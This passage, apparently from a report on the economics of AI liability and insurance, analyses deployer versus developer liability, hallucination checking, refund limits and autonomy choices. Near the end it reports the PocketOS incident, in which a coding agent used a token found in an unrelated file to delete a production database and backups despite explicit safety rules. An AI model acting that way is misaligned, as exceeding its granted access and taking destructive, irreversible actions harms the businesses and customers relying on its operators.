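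Many victims of AI errors cannot bargain beforehand. The Munich publisher had no contract with Google about AI summaries and could not have paid for better ones before the false statements appeared. If people outside the contract seldom sue, the deployer and the vendor may both be happy with a contract that requires neither of them to fix the errors.

The airline also may not be able to tell whether the vendor installed the fix, in which case the vendor could keep the $100,000 payment and do nothing. An indemnity avoids this problem because the airline only has to observe the claim, not the vendor's work.

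An indemnity is worth little, though, if the company behind it can't pay. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". For example, a start-up vendor with $100,000 in assets might have a 10% chance each year of causing a $1,000,000 loss. Spending $30,000 would remove that risk and prevent an average loss of $100,000 a year. But the start-up can lose no more than its assets, so its own expected loss is only $10,000 and it skips the precaution. It might also sign an indemnity for the full million, since the promise costs it nothing extra.

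The airline could require the vendor to carry $1,000,000 of insurance. The insurer would expect to pay about $100,000 a year in claims, so if the $30,000 precaution cut the vendor's premium by nearly $100,000, the vendor would find it worth buying. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the vendor has taken the precaution.

### How insurance weakens care and how insurers restore it

Insurance can weaken care because the policyholder no longer bears the whole loss, an effect that economists call moral hazard. In the first table, it removed the airline's reason to restrict scope. But that table left out the premium. If the insurer charged every airline the same amount, including the premium would change nothing. Suppose instead that the insurer knows which measures each airline has taken and charges what it expects to pay:

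| Measures in place | Cost of measures | Premium | Airline's uninsured loss | Airline's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $500,000 | $300,000 | $800,000 |
| Check | $50,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $450,000 |
| Check and scope restriction | $200,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| All three | $380,000 | $0 | $0 | $380,000 |

(Real losses vary from year to year, so even a careful airline would pay a premium, which would also cover the insurer's expenses.) The airline now restricts scope as well, because this cuts its premium by $300,000. It still skips human review, because the vendor would have borne half of the $200,000 of harm that review prevents.

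*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists other ways to limit moral hazard. Insurers can leave part of the loss with the policyholder through a deductible, monitor its behaviour, require particular safety practices, or refuse to pay when the policyholder breaks the policy's terms. The insurer in the example could cover only airlines that don't let the agent handle refund exceptions.

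All of this requires information that insurers often lack. Trout and colleagues point out that two voice agents giving financial advice can look alike to an insurer even though only one has strong filters and human oversight. If both companies pay the same premium, the careful one is overcharged to cover the careless one's risk and may leave, a problem insurers call adverse selection. Questionnaires are only a partial solution, since applicants often answer them wrongly, sometimes on purpose. A deployer can also change its agent many times before the policy comes up for renewal.

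The report therefore recommends audits and repeated technical tests. An insurer would ask whether the agent only recommends actions or also carries them out, and ideally how often human reviewers override it. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires quarterly performance tests for certification. The report discloses a conflict of interest, since its lead author's employer maintains that standard and stands to gain if insurers adopt it.

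### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Most insurance for AI errors is still unintended. Trout and colleagues estimate that as of March 2026 over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent coverage", older kinds of policy that never mention AI but may cover it anyway. An insurer that hasn't asked about a customer's AI agent can't charge less for a safe one, so silent coverage gives customers less reason to prevent errors, without any of the corrections described above. Underwriters may also be too confident in their policyholders. Nearly half of those surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but in a separate survey only one business in five reported having a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

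Insurers have begun to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy forms for American insurers, has offered standard wording for this since January 2026. WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. General liability policies mostly cover injuries, property damage and some other claims, such as defamation, so these exclusions matter more to a company whose AI falsely calls someone a criminal than to an airline whose AI misstates a refund rule. The airline would more likely claim on its professional liability policy, which insurers can restrict in the same way.

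An exclusion puts the loss back on the deployer. A solvent airline then has more reason to take care or to use the agent less, but if a deployer has no money, the people it harms may not be compensated. In one survey that the report cites, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors.

Some insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. They either add it to an existing policy, often with a lower limit for AI losses, or sell a separate policy that can cover false answers, leaked data and reputational harm. Trout and colleagues describe these policies as expensive and often narrow, and say the highest limits, $50 million, are a tenth or a hundredth of what the largest deployments will need. A Munich Re executive expects exclusions to create "repurchase demand", as companies buy back the cover they have lost.

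Even these policies may exclude failures of the underlying model. Three developers supply over 80% of the models that businesses use, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once. The report recommends excluding such losses for now. An airline could then have a developer that disclaims accuracy and an insurer that excludes the developer's mistakes. If it had no indemnity from its vendor either, it would bear the whole $1,000,000 and have reason to buy all three measures.

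Whether the exclusion applied would depend on why the agent gave the wrong answer. The model may have invented the refund rule, or the airline may have supplied an old copy. Trout and colleagues say that without proper logs it is often impossible to tell which happened. Insurers usually have to prove that an exclusion applies, so a deployer might gain from keeping poor records. An insurer can prevent this by making good logs a condition of cover.

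### Whether insurers make companies safer

Insurers have helped to reduce harm in some industries. American anaesthetists faced rising malpractice premiums in the 1970s, and their professional society and insurers later began pooling confidential claims data to find out what was going wrong. Doctors who adopted the resulting practices got 15–25% off their premiums. By the 1990s, deaths had fallen from about 1 in 10,000 patients to 1 in 100,000, according to Trout and colleagues. They also credit insurers' crash-safety ratings with much of a 27% fall in the risk of serious injury or death when a car rolls over. Neither comparison isolates the insurers' effect, because medicine and car design were improving for other reasons too, and Trout and colleagues chose these cases as examples of success.

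Cyber insurance has a more mixed record, and it is probably a closer parallel to AI. Insurers now commonly require basic protections such as a second login step. They could have done so sooner, but they had little leverage while they were competing hard for customers. Trout and colleagues think that earlier requirements might have reduced the surge in ransomware (attacks that lock a company's data until it pays) that drove up premiums in 2020 and 2021. Policies cover only 28% of the losses in an average breach, so insured companies still bear most of the cost.

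Trout concludes that insurance has the most potential to improve safety where accidents are catastrophic and hurt people who aren't the company's customers. It has much less potential for small risks and for harm from products, where customers' reactions already add to the pressure from liability. On that reasoning, insurers will probably do little to prevent misquoted refund rules, many of which would also cost less than the deductible. They could do more about an agent that might delete the records of many other companies.

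Critics of relying on insurers have found that some insurers encouraged policyholders to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information, and Trout also collects these examples. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) describes how this happens after a data breach. Lawyers often run the investigation so that its findings stay confidential, and they may tell the technical investigators not to write a final report or recommend improvements, because a plaintiff could use either in court. The company may never properly learn what went wrong, and its insurer can't use the findings to set better requirements for other policyholders.

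The same could happen after an AI agent's error. Trout and colleagues want insurers to encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. These reports would help insurers learn which safeguards work, but a deployer still facing lawsuits would be producing evidence against itself. Unless the law kept such reports out of court, the deployer might accept a smaller insurance payment to avoid writing one.

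## What changes when the developer bears the loss instead of the deployer

An airline that pays for its AI agent's mistakes can test the agent, restrict it or have staff check its answers, but it usually can't make the underlying model more accurate. The developer can, though under contracts like Anthropic's it pays little when the model is wrong. Moving the loss to the developer would give it a reason to improve the model, but also give the deployer less reason to check what the model produces. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) analyses this trade-off mathematically.

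### A sale that depends on an AI's answer

De Chiara and colleagues describe an expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, who must choose between a safe option and a risky one and can ask an AI for advice. A travel agency could face the same choice if it can sell a cheap connection through a third country that turns away some travellers without a transit visa. Suppose the agency asks an AI whether each traveller needs the visa.

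The numbers below come from an example in the paper, and one unit could stand for $10. A sale earns the agency 4. If the traveller turns out to need a visa, she loses 20 and the agency loses 4 in reputation. Three in ten travellers need one. Without the AI, an average sale would bring 4 minus 30% of the combined losses of 24, or −3.2, so the agency wouldn't sell the connection.

The AI's accuracy is the probability that its answer rests on correct information. The rest of the time it hallucinates, and its answer is no better than a coin toss. An AI with an accuracy of 0.5 therefore gives the right answer 75% of the time. An employee can check an answer for 0.2. The check exposes 80% of hallucinations and never flags an answer that rests on correct information. If the check exposes a hallucination, the agency knows no more than it did before asking, so it should decline the sale.

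Everyone knows the technology's baseline accuracy. The developer can pay to raise it, but the deployer can't see how much the developer has spent, which is the problem of hidden accuracy. The deployer can only estimate the AI's worth from what the developer has reason to spend, and the developer charges that amount.

### When the deployer is liable

At an accuracy of 0.5, the AI's answer is to go ahead for 600 of every 1,000 travellers. The agency can sell to all 600 or have an employee check those answers first.

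| Per 1,000 travellers | Sells without checking | Checks first |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to travellers who need no visa | 525 | 385 |
| Sales to travellers who need one | 75 | 15 |
| Gain from the good sales | 2,100 | 1,540 |
| Loss from the bad sales | 1,500 | 300 |
| Cost of checking | 0 | 120 |
| Surplus | 600 | 1,120 |

Each bad sale loses 20 overall, because the 4 that the agency earns cancels out the 4 it loses in reputation. Checking stops 60 bad sales, but also 140 good ones in which the AI guessed correctly. It is still worthwhile, with a surplus of 1.12 per traveller compared with 0.6 without it.

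If accuracy is *a*, the surplus per traveller is 3.08*a* − 0.42 with checking and 4.4*a* − 1.6 without. When accuracy is below about 0.14, both surpluses are negative, so a liable deployer doesn't act on the AI at all. Between about 0.14 and 0.89, the deployer checks favourable answers, and above that it relies on them unchecked. Because the deployer bears every loss, these are also the best choices for everyone together.

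The developer, however, invests nothing in extra accuracy, because the spending would be wasted. The deployer can't see the improvement, so it doesn't raise the price, and the developer pays no damages that it could reduce. The deployer understands this and pays only for baseline accuracy.

### When the developer is liable

Now suppose the developer compensates travellers whenever the agency followed a favourable answer that was wrong. (If the agency ignores a warning from the AI, it still pays itself.) A bad sale happens when the traveller needs a visa, the AI hallucinates and the coin toss comes out in favour of selling. The developer's expected damages are therefore

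0.3 × (1 − *a*)/2 × 20 = 3(1 − *a*)

The developer's marginal gain from accuracy is qH/2, where q is the probability that the risky option does harm and H is the size of that harm. Here that gain is 3, so raising accuracy by 0.01 saves the developer 0.03 per traveller.

In the example, raising accuracy by Δ from a baseline of *a*₀ costs 10[Δ(1 + *a*₀)]²/2, so the same improvement costs more when the AI is already more accurate. At a baseline of 0.5, the marginal cost of accuracy is 22.5Δ. The developer stops when this reaches 3, having raised accuracy by 0.133, to 0.633, at a total cost of 0.2.

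The deployer, meanwhile, stops checking and sells whenever the AI's answer is favourable. On a bad sale it earns 4 and loses 4, so it breaks even. Checking could leave it worse off, because if an employee exposed a hallucination and the developer could prove it, the deployer would have to pay the damages itself.

The surplus is then 1.19 before the developer's investment and 0.99 after it, compared with 1.12 when the deployer is liable. The AI has become more accurate, yet 55 of every 1,000 travellers buy a connection they can't use, up from 15.

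### Why the better rule changes as models improve

Compared with an unchecked AI at baseline accuracy, making the deployer liable adds the value of checking, while making the developer liable adds the value of the developer's investment minus its cost.

| Baseline accuracy | Value of checking | Net value of investment | Surplus, deployer liable | Surplus, developer liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 1.12 | 0.99 |
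| 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 2.04 | 2.19 |

Checking the AI's answers and investing in its accuracy both become less valuable as baseline accuracy rises, but the value of checking falls faster. When the AI rarely hallucinates, an employee who checks its answers finds few errors but still costs 0.2 per answer. Investment becomes more expensive too, but each improvement still prevents bad sales and allows more good ones. Developer liability and deployer liability are equally good at a baseline accuracy of about 0.65. De Chiara and colleagues prove that developer liability is always better above some level of accuracy, and that this level is lower than the one at which a liable deployer would stop checking.

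By contrast, when a model's baseline accuracy is very poor, between about 0.14 and 0.23, the AI is used only if the deployer is liable. A liable developer wouldn't sell, because it would expect its costs and damages to exceed anything it could charge.

The crossover point varies greatly with how well people check the AI's output. If the employee caught only half of the hallucinations instead of 80%, developer liability would be better at every baseline at which anyone used the AI. The case for deployer liability therefore depends on reviewers finding errors, which they may fail to do if they are tired or trust the AI too much.

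Developer liability is also better when the risky option is safe enough to take without advice. In the example, this holds if fewer than one in six travellers need a visa. The agency then makes the same decisions about selling and checking under both rules, but the developer improves the AI only if it is liable.

Developer liability can produce a larger surplus but also more victims. At a baseline of 0.8, its surplus is larger because the agency makes more good sales and saves the cost of checking, but about 16 travellers per 1,000 are turned away, compared with 6 under deployer liability. That comparison assumes that every victim receives full compensation. If many never claim, as with most small errors, the ten extra victims per 1,000 matter more and the developer has less reason to invest.

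This result would also be hard to write into law. The same model can be very accurate on baggage rules and poor on transit visas, so the best rule could differ between two questions from the same customer. Courts would have to revisit the rule as models improved.

### When reputation makes the deployer check anyway

A deployer with more to lose from bad publicity may check favourable answers even if the developer pays the damages. For example, if each stranded traveller costs the agency 20 in lost business instead of 4, the agency checks these answers when accuracy is between about 0.10 and 0.83. If the agency were liable as well, it would check them when accuracy is between about 0.25 and 0.96.

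Developer liability can therefore lead to too much checking as well as too little. At an accuracy of 0.2, the AI is too unreliable to be worth using. A liable deployer would ignore it, but a deployer that risked only its reputation would use it and check its answers. At 0.9, the deployer that risked only its reputation would skip worthwhile checks.

Checking also changes what the developer does. Only a fifth of the hallucinations get past the employee, so the developer's expected damages fall from 3(1 − *a*) to 0.6(1 − *a*). If m is the share of hallucinations that a check exposes, the marginal gain from accuracy falls from qH/2 to (1 − m)qH/2, here from 3 to 0.6. At a baseline of 0.5, the developer now raises accuracy by only 0.027 instead of 0.133. (In the original example this doesn't happen under ordinary developer liability, because the deployer never checks.)

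Even so, developer liability is better in this case, with a surplus of 0.97 against 0.88 under deployer liability. The deployer checks under either rule, and making the developer liable increases investment slightly. A large reputational penalty can therefore strengthen the argument for moving the legal loss to the developer, because the penalty already gives the deployer a reason to be careful.

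Better error detection by employees and a better baseline can both do harm. If employees learned to catch 90% of hallucinations, the developer's marginal gain would halve again to 0.3, and it would build a less accurate AI. De Chiara and colleagues show that accuracy can fall further than it should, because the developer ignores the deployer's losses from errors. With the larger reputational loss, the agency stops checking once the baseline passes about 0.815, and the surplus drops from 2.06 to 2.03. Continuing to check would give a better result, but the agency leaves the damages to the developer.

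### Splitting the loss

Making each company pay part of the damages looks like a natural compromise. De Chiara and colleagues find that a larger share for the deployer improves its decisions and reduces the developer's investment, so the best split depends on which matters more. Applying their formulas to the travel agency, with its original reputational loss of 4 and a baseline of 0.5, shows that the effect can be abrupt:

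| Deployer's share of damages | Does the deployer check? | Final accuracy | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No | 0.633 | 0.99 |
| 50% | No | 0.567 | 0.84 |
| 60% | Yes | 0.511 | 1.15 |
| 100% | Yes | 0.500 | 1.12 |

An equal split is the worst of the four. It halves the developer's reason to invest, but the deployer's half of the damages is still too small to make checking worthwhile. When the deployer's share is 60%, it starts to check, and the result is slightly better than making either company pay everything. The mock jurors described earlier often disagreed by more than ten percentage points about the same case, so a jury could easily set the share on the wrong side of such a threshold. A company that can't predict which side the jury will choose has to plan for an average.

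In the travel agency's case, checking and accuracy can partly replace each other, but sometimes both precautions are essential. *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car, which needs both reliable sensors and working software. In the paper's numerical example, the probability of a €1 million accident is 3% if two companies are both careful and 5% if either is careless, so expected harm is €20,000 lower when both are careful.

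If the two companies split the damages equally, each saves only €10,000 by being careful. Suppose care costs the developer €12,000 and the deployer €5,000. Spending €17,000 to save €20,000 is worthwhile, but the developer won't spend its part. The deployer then has no reason to spend its €5,000, because its care achieves nothing unless the developer is careful too. Even when care costs each company less than €10,000, each may decide not to spend the money because it doubts that the other will be careful.

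Buiten and colleagues suggest a way to give both companies the full incentive to take care. After an accident, each careless company would pay €400,000. At a 5% probability of an accident, it would expect to pay €20,000, which equals all the harm its carelessness adds. To set that sum, though, a court would need to know both the actual probability of an accident and the probability with proper care, and it will rarely know either for a new AI system.

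### Making the developer pay once the deployer has checked

Another rule, which De Chiara and colleagues call "AI-Developer Conditional liability", makes the deployer liable unless it checked the AI's answer, in which case the developer pays. The deployer checks to avoid paying damages, and the developer invests because the check will miss some hallucinations.

If the agency can prove both that it checked and what it found, this rule yields a surplus of about 1.19 at a baseline of 0.5, more than under either simple rule. At a baseline of 0.8 the surplus is about 2.10, more than under deployer liability but less than under ordinary developer liability. The developer's marginal gain is only 0.6 because the agency is checking, so the developer invests little. The agency also keeps checking until accuracy reaches about 0.93, although checks stop being worth their cost at 0.89. Beyond 0.93 the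 agency prefers to skip the check and accept liability, so the developer has no reason to invest.

The rule works much less well if the agency can prove only that a check took place. It could then pay for the check, ignore any hallucination the employee found, make the sale and leave the developer to pay the damages. At a baseline of 0.5, the surplus would be about 0.86, which is lower than under ordinary developer liability, because the agency would be paying for checks that change nothing.

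Much therefore depends on which records the agency keeps. A log showing only that an employee opened an answer and clicked "approve" is very weak evidence. Recording which source the employee consulted and which sales the agency then declined provides stronger evidence, but these records cost more to keep and to argue over in court. De Chiara and colleagues accept that the legal costs of such a rule might be unreasonably high.

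### When the deployer can see accuracy

All these compromises are needed because the developer's investment is hidden. If the deployer could see the AI's accuracy before buying, deployer liability would give the best possible result:

| Rule | Surplus at baseline 0.5 | Surplus at baseline 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer liable | 1.12 | 2.04 |
| Developer liable | 0.99 | 2.19 |
| Developer liable after a provable check | 1.19 | 2.10 |
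| Deployer liable, accuracy visible | 1.33 | 2.22 |

A liable deployer will pay more for an AI that makes fewer expensive mistakes. If the deployer can see the improvement, the developer can charge for it, so the developer invests even though it owes no damages. At a baseline accuracy of 0.5, the developer would raise accuracy to about 0.64 and the deployer would keep checking. At a baseline of 0.8, it matters less whether the deployer can see the improvement, because ordinary developer liability already comes within 0.03 of the best result.

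This agrees with Hay and Spier's older analysis of guns, cars and lawnmowers, *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (2005). It assumes that buyers can see exactly how safe a product is, that manufacturers compete, and that buyers may harm other people with the product. If buyers can pay for all the harm they cause, the law should make only them liable, because they will then use the product carefully, pay extra for worthwhile safety features and buy it only when its benefits exceed its full cost. A buyer can see whether a lawnmower has a guard, even though the manufacturer can't see how carefully the buyer uses it. In the travel agency's case, neither company can see the other's precautions, so no simple rule gets everything right.

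Hay and Spier change their answer when buyers can't pay for all the harm they cause, and would have the developer pay the rest. Suppose a deployer with $200,000 in assets causes $1,000,000 of harm. The deployer would pay $200,000 and the developer $800,000. The deployer would still take too little care, but because the two companies would bear the whole loss, the developer would have a reason to make the product safer and the product's price would reflect the harm.

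That solution can go badly wrong when buyers differ. In one of their examples, a product costs $10 to make. Ninety-nine percent of buyers cause no harm and value it at $12.99. The other 1% cause $300 of harm each and value it at $310.01. None of the buyers can pay damages. If the manufacturer has to pay for the harm, its average cost is $13, so it must charge at least that much, and the harmless buyers leave. The price then rises to $310 because only the harmful buyers remain. Per 100 original buyers, the product's total benefit, net of production costs and harm, falls from about $296 to one cent.

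An AI developer would face the same problem if it charged the same price to a shop that uses its model to write product descriptions and a start-up that uses it to give medical advice. But unlike gunmakers, developers often know which account is using the model and can monitor some of that use, so they could charge more for risky uses or refuse them. That would limit the harm to low-risk customers, though it would also make the developer responsible for judging how its customers use the model.

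### When deployers compete and bargain with the developer

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a developer that sells to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The deployers bear all the losses from errors and the developer pays no damages, but the developer still has a reason to invest in safety.

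The developer first decides how much safety training to give its model, then negotiates a fee with each deployer separately. Each deployer can add its own safety training, for example on its private data, before the deployers compete for customers. Unlike in the first analysis, the deployers know how safe the model is when they negotiate. A safer model saves them money, and the developer can claim part of that saving through a higher fee.

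The developer may still invest too little, because it gets only part of what its customers gain. Suppose it charges a flat subscription and has half the bargaining power, so it captures half the gain. Suppose also that its general training data transfers only moderately well to the deployers' tasks (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1). As long as deployers add their own safety training, the developer then collects only a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's profit. The deployers would gain by jointly paying the developer to collect more, but each negotiates alone and would rather let the others pay.

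This shortfall doesn't necessarily make the final products less safe. Tsoy finds that deployers make up for missing developer training with their own until they reach the level of safety that suits them. Five travel agencies might each pay to fix the same fault when the developer could have fixed it once for all of them. The developer's underinvestment then mainly wastes money. It reduces safety only when the best level of developer training is so high that deployers would have had no reason to add to it.

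Competition has the opposite effect on deployers. A deployer that reduces its error costs can offer a better deal and take customers from its rivals. It counts those customers as a gain, although the industry as a whole gains nothing from the switch. Suppose five deployers offer moderately close substitutes (again 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the safety data halves the avoidable cost of errors. Each deployer then values a cost reduction at 2.33 times its value to the industry, and aims for a level of safety about 53% higher than the level that would maximise industry profit.

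That isn't necessarily too much safety. If customers' gains from lower prices also count, the best level in this example is about 3.5% higher than the one the deployers choose. With closer substitutes, the deployers would go past the best level too. This measure still leaves out harm to customers that the deployers never pay for, and counting that harm would often justify more safety.

Adding competitors doesn't always increase spending on safety. Each deployer then sells less and earns less from any improvement, so it sets a lower safety target. But the developer's incentive to make its model safer grows with the number of customers that will pay for the improvement.

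In an extension, Tsoy moves part of the deployers' existing liability to the developer. Investment and profits stay the same, and the developer raises its fees to cover the damages. This result is much like Coase's argument about bargaining and has a similar requirement. In this version, the developer and each deployer also negotiate over the deployer's safety spending, so each must be able to observe what the other does. De Chiara and colleagues drop that assumption, and in their analysis who pays affects how accurate the AI becomes.

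Visibility alone, then, does not guarantee that a developer will invest the right amount. It is enough in De Chiara and colleagues' analysis because a single developer captures everything its customer gains. Tsoy's developer has to share that gain, which is probably more realistic for large deployers that can negotiate their fees. He also assumes that deployers are alike and that AI doesn't transform their industry, and he leaves out catastrophic errors.

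### How much public tests reveal

If deployers could rely on public tests, accuracy would be less hidden and developers could earn money by improving it. De Chiara and colleagues think it is realistic to assume that accuracy is hidden, because developers often keep their training data and model designs secret, so the public knows only how accurate an off-the-shelf model is in general. But anyone with access to a model can test it without knowing those secrets, by asking it questions and counting the wrong answers.

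A single score can still mislead. Suppose a test reports how often a model guesses wrongly instead of admitting it doesn't know. A model that knew 95% of the answers and guessed wrongly on 60% of the rest would give 3 wrong answers per 100 questions. A model that knew 60% and guessed wrongly on 10% of the rest would give 4, despite its much better score. A deployer needs to know both how much a model knows and how often it guesses wrongly on the rest, for the version and settings it plans to use.

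Which test matters also depends on the job. A deployer choosing a model to answer visa questions should probably care most about how often it guesses. A deployer whose agent issues refunds unsupervised should also care how often the model breaks its instructions to finish a task.

If deployers choose models by their guessing rates on tests like these, developers have a reason to reduce guessing on those tests. They gain nothing from improvements that no test measures, such as pointing out that two of an airline's refund documents contradict each other. The tests also evaluate models on their own, while a customer deals with a system that includes the vendor's instructions, the airline's documents and any automated checks.

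A deployer can fill some of these gaps with its own tests. Ryanair's 12,000 test questions could easily distinguish a model with a 1% error rate from one with a 2% rate, since it would expect about 120 errors from the first and 240 from the second. A small travel agency with 200 test questions would expect two errors and four, and could easily see three from each. A deployer that size can learn little about a model's accuracy from its own tests, so the case for making the developer pay is stronger.

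## How blame affects what an AI agent is allowed to do

A deployer that can't make a model more accurate can still limit the harm from its errors. An airline might let its agent read bookings but not change them, or let it change bookings but not move money. It might also let the agent pay refunds up to a fixed sum and require a clerk's approval for anything larger. Each added permission makes the agent more autonomous, which saves staff time but adds a way for its errors to cause harm.

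IMDA prefers hard limits like these to written instructions, and the limits usually determine how much damage an agent can do. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Brinsa (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to draft a reply to a complaint. The deployer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the application's developer has set it to send messages without confirmation. If the agent then emails private information to a stranger, the user's request explains very little of the harm.

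Regulators may look at those settings when they assign fault. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency. In September 2026, he said he would resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He said that when companies had claimed an AI slipped out of human control, the records later showed that it had done what it was told. Brinsa points out that this is one official's view and not yet law. But if regulators trace harm to whoever granted the access, a deployer can reduce its legal exposure by granting less.

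### A refund limit

Suppose a clerk costs the airline $4 per refund request and the agent costs almost nothing. In 1% of requests, the agent pays out money the airline doesn't owe. In another 1%, it cancels a trip the passenger wanted to keep. She gets her fare back, but a new ticket costs twice as much, so her loss equals the refund. For simplicity, clerks make no mistakes, and the average refund in each step below is at that step's midpoint.

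| Change in the agent's limit | Extra requests per year | Staff cost saved | Refunds paid by mistake | Passengers' losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $100 | 20,000 | $80,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $100 to $200 | 10,000 | $40,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| $200 to $300 | 10,000 | $40,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| $300 to $400 | 10,000 | $40,000 | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| $400 to $500 | 10,000 | $40,000 | $45,000 | $45,000 |

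The airline loses the money from mistaken refunds whoever is blamed. If it also bears all of the passengers' losses, it sets the limit at $200, because raising it to $300 would save $40,000 but cause $50,000 in combined losses. If it bears only 30% of the passengers' losses, that increase costs it $32,500, so it sets the limit at $300. If it bears none of them, it sets the limit at $400. It never goes to $500, because the additional mistaken refunds alone would cost it more than it saved.

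Blame matters most for permissions whose errors harm people other than the deployer, especially the power to refuse refunds. An airline that wrongly refuses a refund keeps the money unless the customer complains. If it expects few complaints, it might limit how much its agent can pay out but let the agent refuse claims of any size.

Lost business can also lead the airline to lower the limit. Raising the limit from $200 to $300 adds 100 wrongly cancelled trips. At a loss share of 0.3, the airline would return to $200 if each of those trips cost it more than $75 in future profit.

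The airline would probably want a daily limit on total refunds as well as a limit on each one. If a fault made the agent approve every request, it could pay out 1,000 refunds of $200 before anybody noticed.

### Why firms may choose too much autonomy

An agent may be able to cause a loss larger than the company could pay. In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua (2024) model this problem for products that can operate partly on their own, such as self-driving cars. In their model, the AI can cause ordinary accidents that hurt third parties, as human users can. It may also create a risk of extreme, large-scale harm, for which full liability is impractical. Chen and Hua examine how liability affects the product's autonomy and the firm's research and development.

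In a hypothetical example, a company's product handles one million tasks a year, and the company decides how many the AI does without a person. Handing the AI the first task saves $10, and the saving per task falls steadily to zero for the last one. Each autonomous task causes an average of $2 in ordinary harm, which the company pays for in full. Each also carries a one-in-500-million chance of a $1 billion disaster, which adds another $2 on average. The company has only $250 million to pay with, so it counts just 50 cents of that second $2.

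The company hands over tasks until the next one would save less than $2.50, which makes 75% of them autonomous. Each autonomous task does an expected $4 of harm when the whole disaster is counted, so the best share of tasks to make autonomous is 60%. Courts could not collect the missing $750 million after a disaster, but they could raise the damages for ordinary accidents to 1.75 times the harm, or $3.50 per task on average. The company would then expect to pay $4 per task in total and would make only 60% of tasks autonomous.

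Higher damages also affect which research is worth paying for. Research that made every kind of accident 5% less likely would save the company 5% of $4 per autonomous task. Society would save the same amount, so the company has the right incentive to fund it. But suppose a research program costs $17,000 a year and reduces only the risk of disaster, by 5%. It saves the company 2.5 cents per autonomous task, which comes to about $19,000 a year at 75% autonomy but only $15,000 at 60%. Under the higher damages, autonomy is 60%, so the company cancels the program because it costs more than it saves.

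| | Autonomous share | Disaster research | Yearly benefit, net of harm and research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages equal ordinary harm | 75% | Yes | $1.74 million |
| Damages are 1.75 times ordinary harm | 60% | No | $1.80 million |
| Best possible result | 61% | Yes | $1.84 million |

Chen and Hua find that the gain from lower autonomy can outweigh the lost research, as it does here. If the research were ten times as effective and ten times as expensive, cancelling it would leave society worse off than the original 75% autonomy did. In the version published in *The Economic Journal*, Chen and Hua add that liability can't achieve full efficiency when research targets extreme risks, and that regulation limiting those risks can do better. In the example, a regulator could require the research.

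Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* that strict liability may also discourage safety measures. Under an influential statement of American product law, a product malfunctions when it departs from what its maker evidently intended. If a developer programs a system to filter harmful content, any harmful content that gets through counts as a malfunction, however careful the design. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax". A spending limit should mostly avoid this tax because ordinary code can enforce the limit almost every time, whereas a filter meant to recognise fraudulent refund requests will sometimes miss one.

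Some scholars would make developers bear more of the loss as agents become more autonomous. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites research finding that operators can do less to prevent harm when a model is more autonomous or when the developer knows much more about it than they do. That is probably true when it comes to supervising individual actions, but the deployer still decides how much autonomy to grant. If the developer paid for all the passengers' losses in the refund example, the airline would raise its agent's limit to $400.

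### The deleted PocketOS database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car-rental businesses. The agent came from the vendor Cursor and was built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the events the next day in a post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with a credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

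To do so, the agent used an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete data. The deletion took nine seconds and also appeared to remove the backups. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but Railway's system did not require confirmation. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of the past three months' bookings.

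Railway later recovered the data. People who deleted a volume through its website already had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but commands sent directly by software took effect at once. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's own account, that Railway extended the 48-hour delay to those commands and also delayed the deletion of backups. The company also promised to make clearer how much access each token gives.

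Crane complained that every token had complete control. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. The narrower tokens he describes work only in one workspace, project or environment. They might not have helped, because PocketOS needed a token that could change domains but couldn't delete data.

Railway mainly reduced the harm from a mistaken deletion. An agent with the same token could still delete the wrong volume, but the volume's owner would have two days to restore it. This kind of protection costs little and leaves the agent useful, but it wouldn't work as well for an agent that sends money or makes promises to customers.

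Railway's motive for the change is unclear. Railway (2026) wrote in its list of product changes only that it made this one after seeing the agent delete the database. The lost data belonged to PocketOS, so Railway's direct loss was probably small. Crane had publicly blamed both Railway and Cursor and contacted lawyers, and at least one other customer asked on Railway's forum whether the company would change its system. Fear of losing customers probably played a part, but extending an existing safeguard cost so little that Railway might have done it without public pressure. In the post, Crane demanded changes from the vendors but didn't mention any new limits on PocketOS's own agents.

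### Anthropic's internet access

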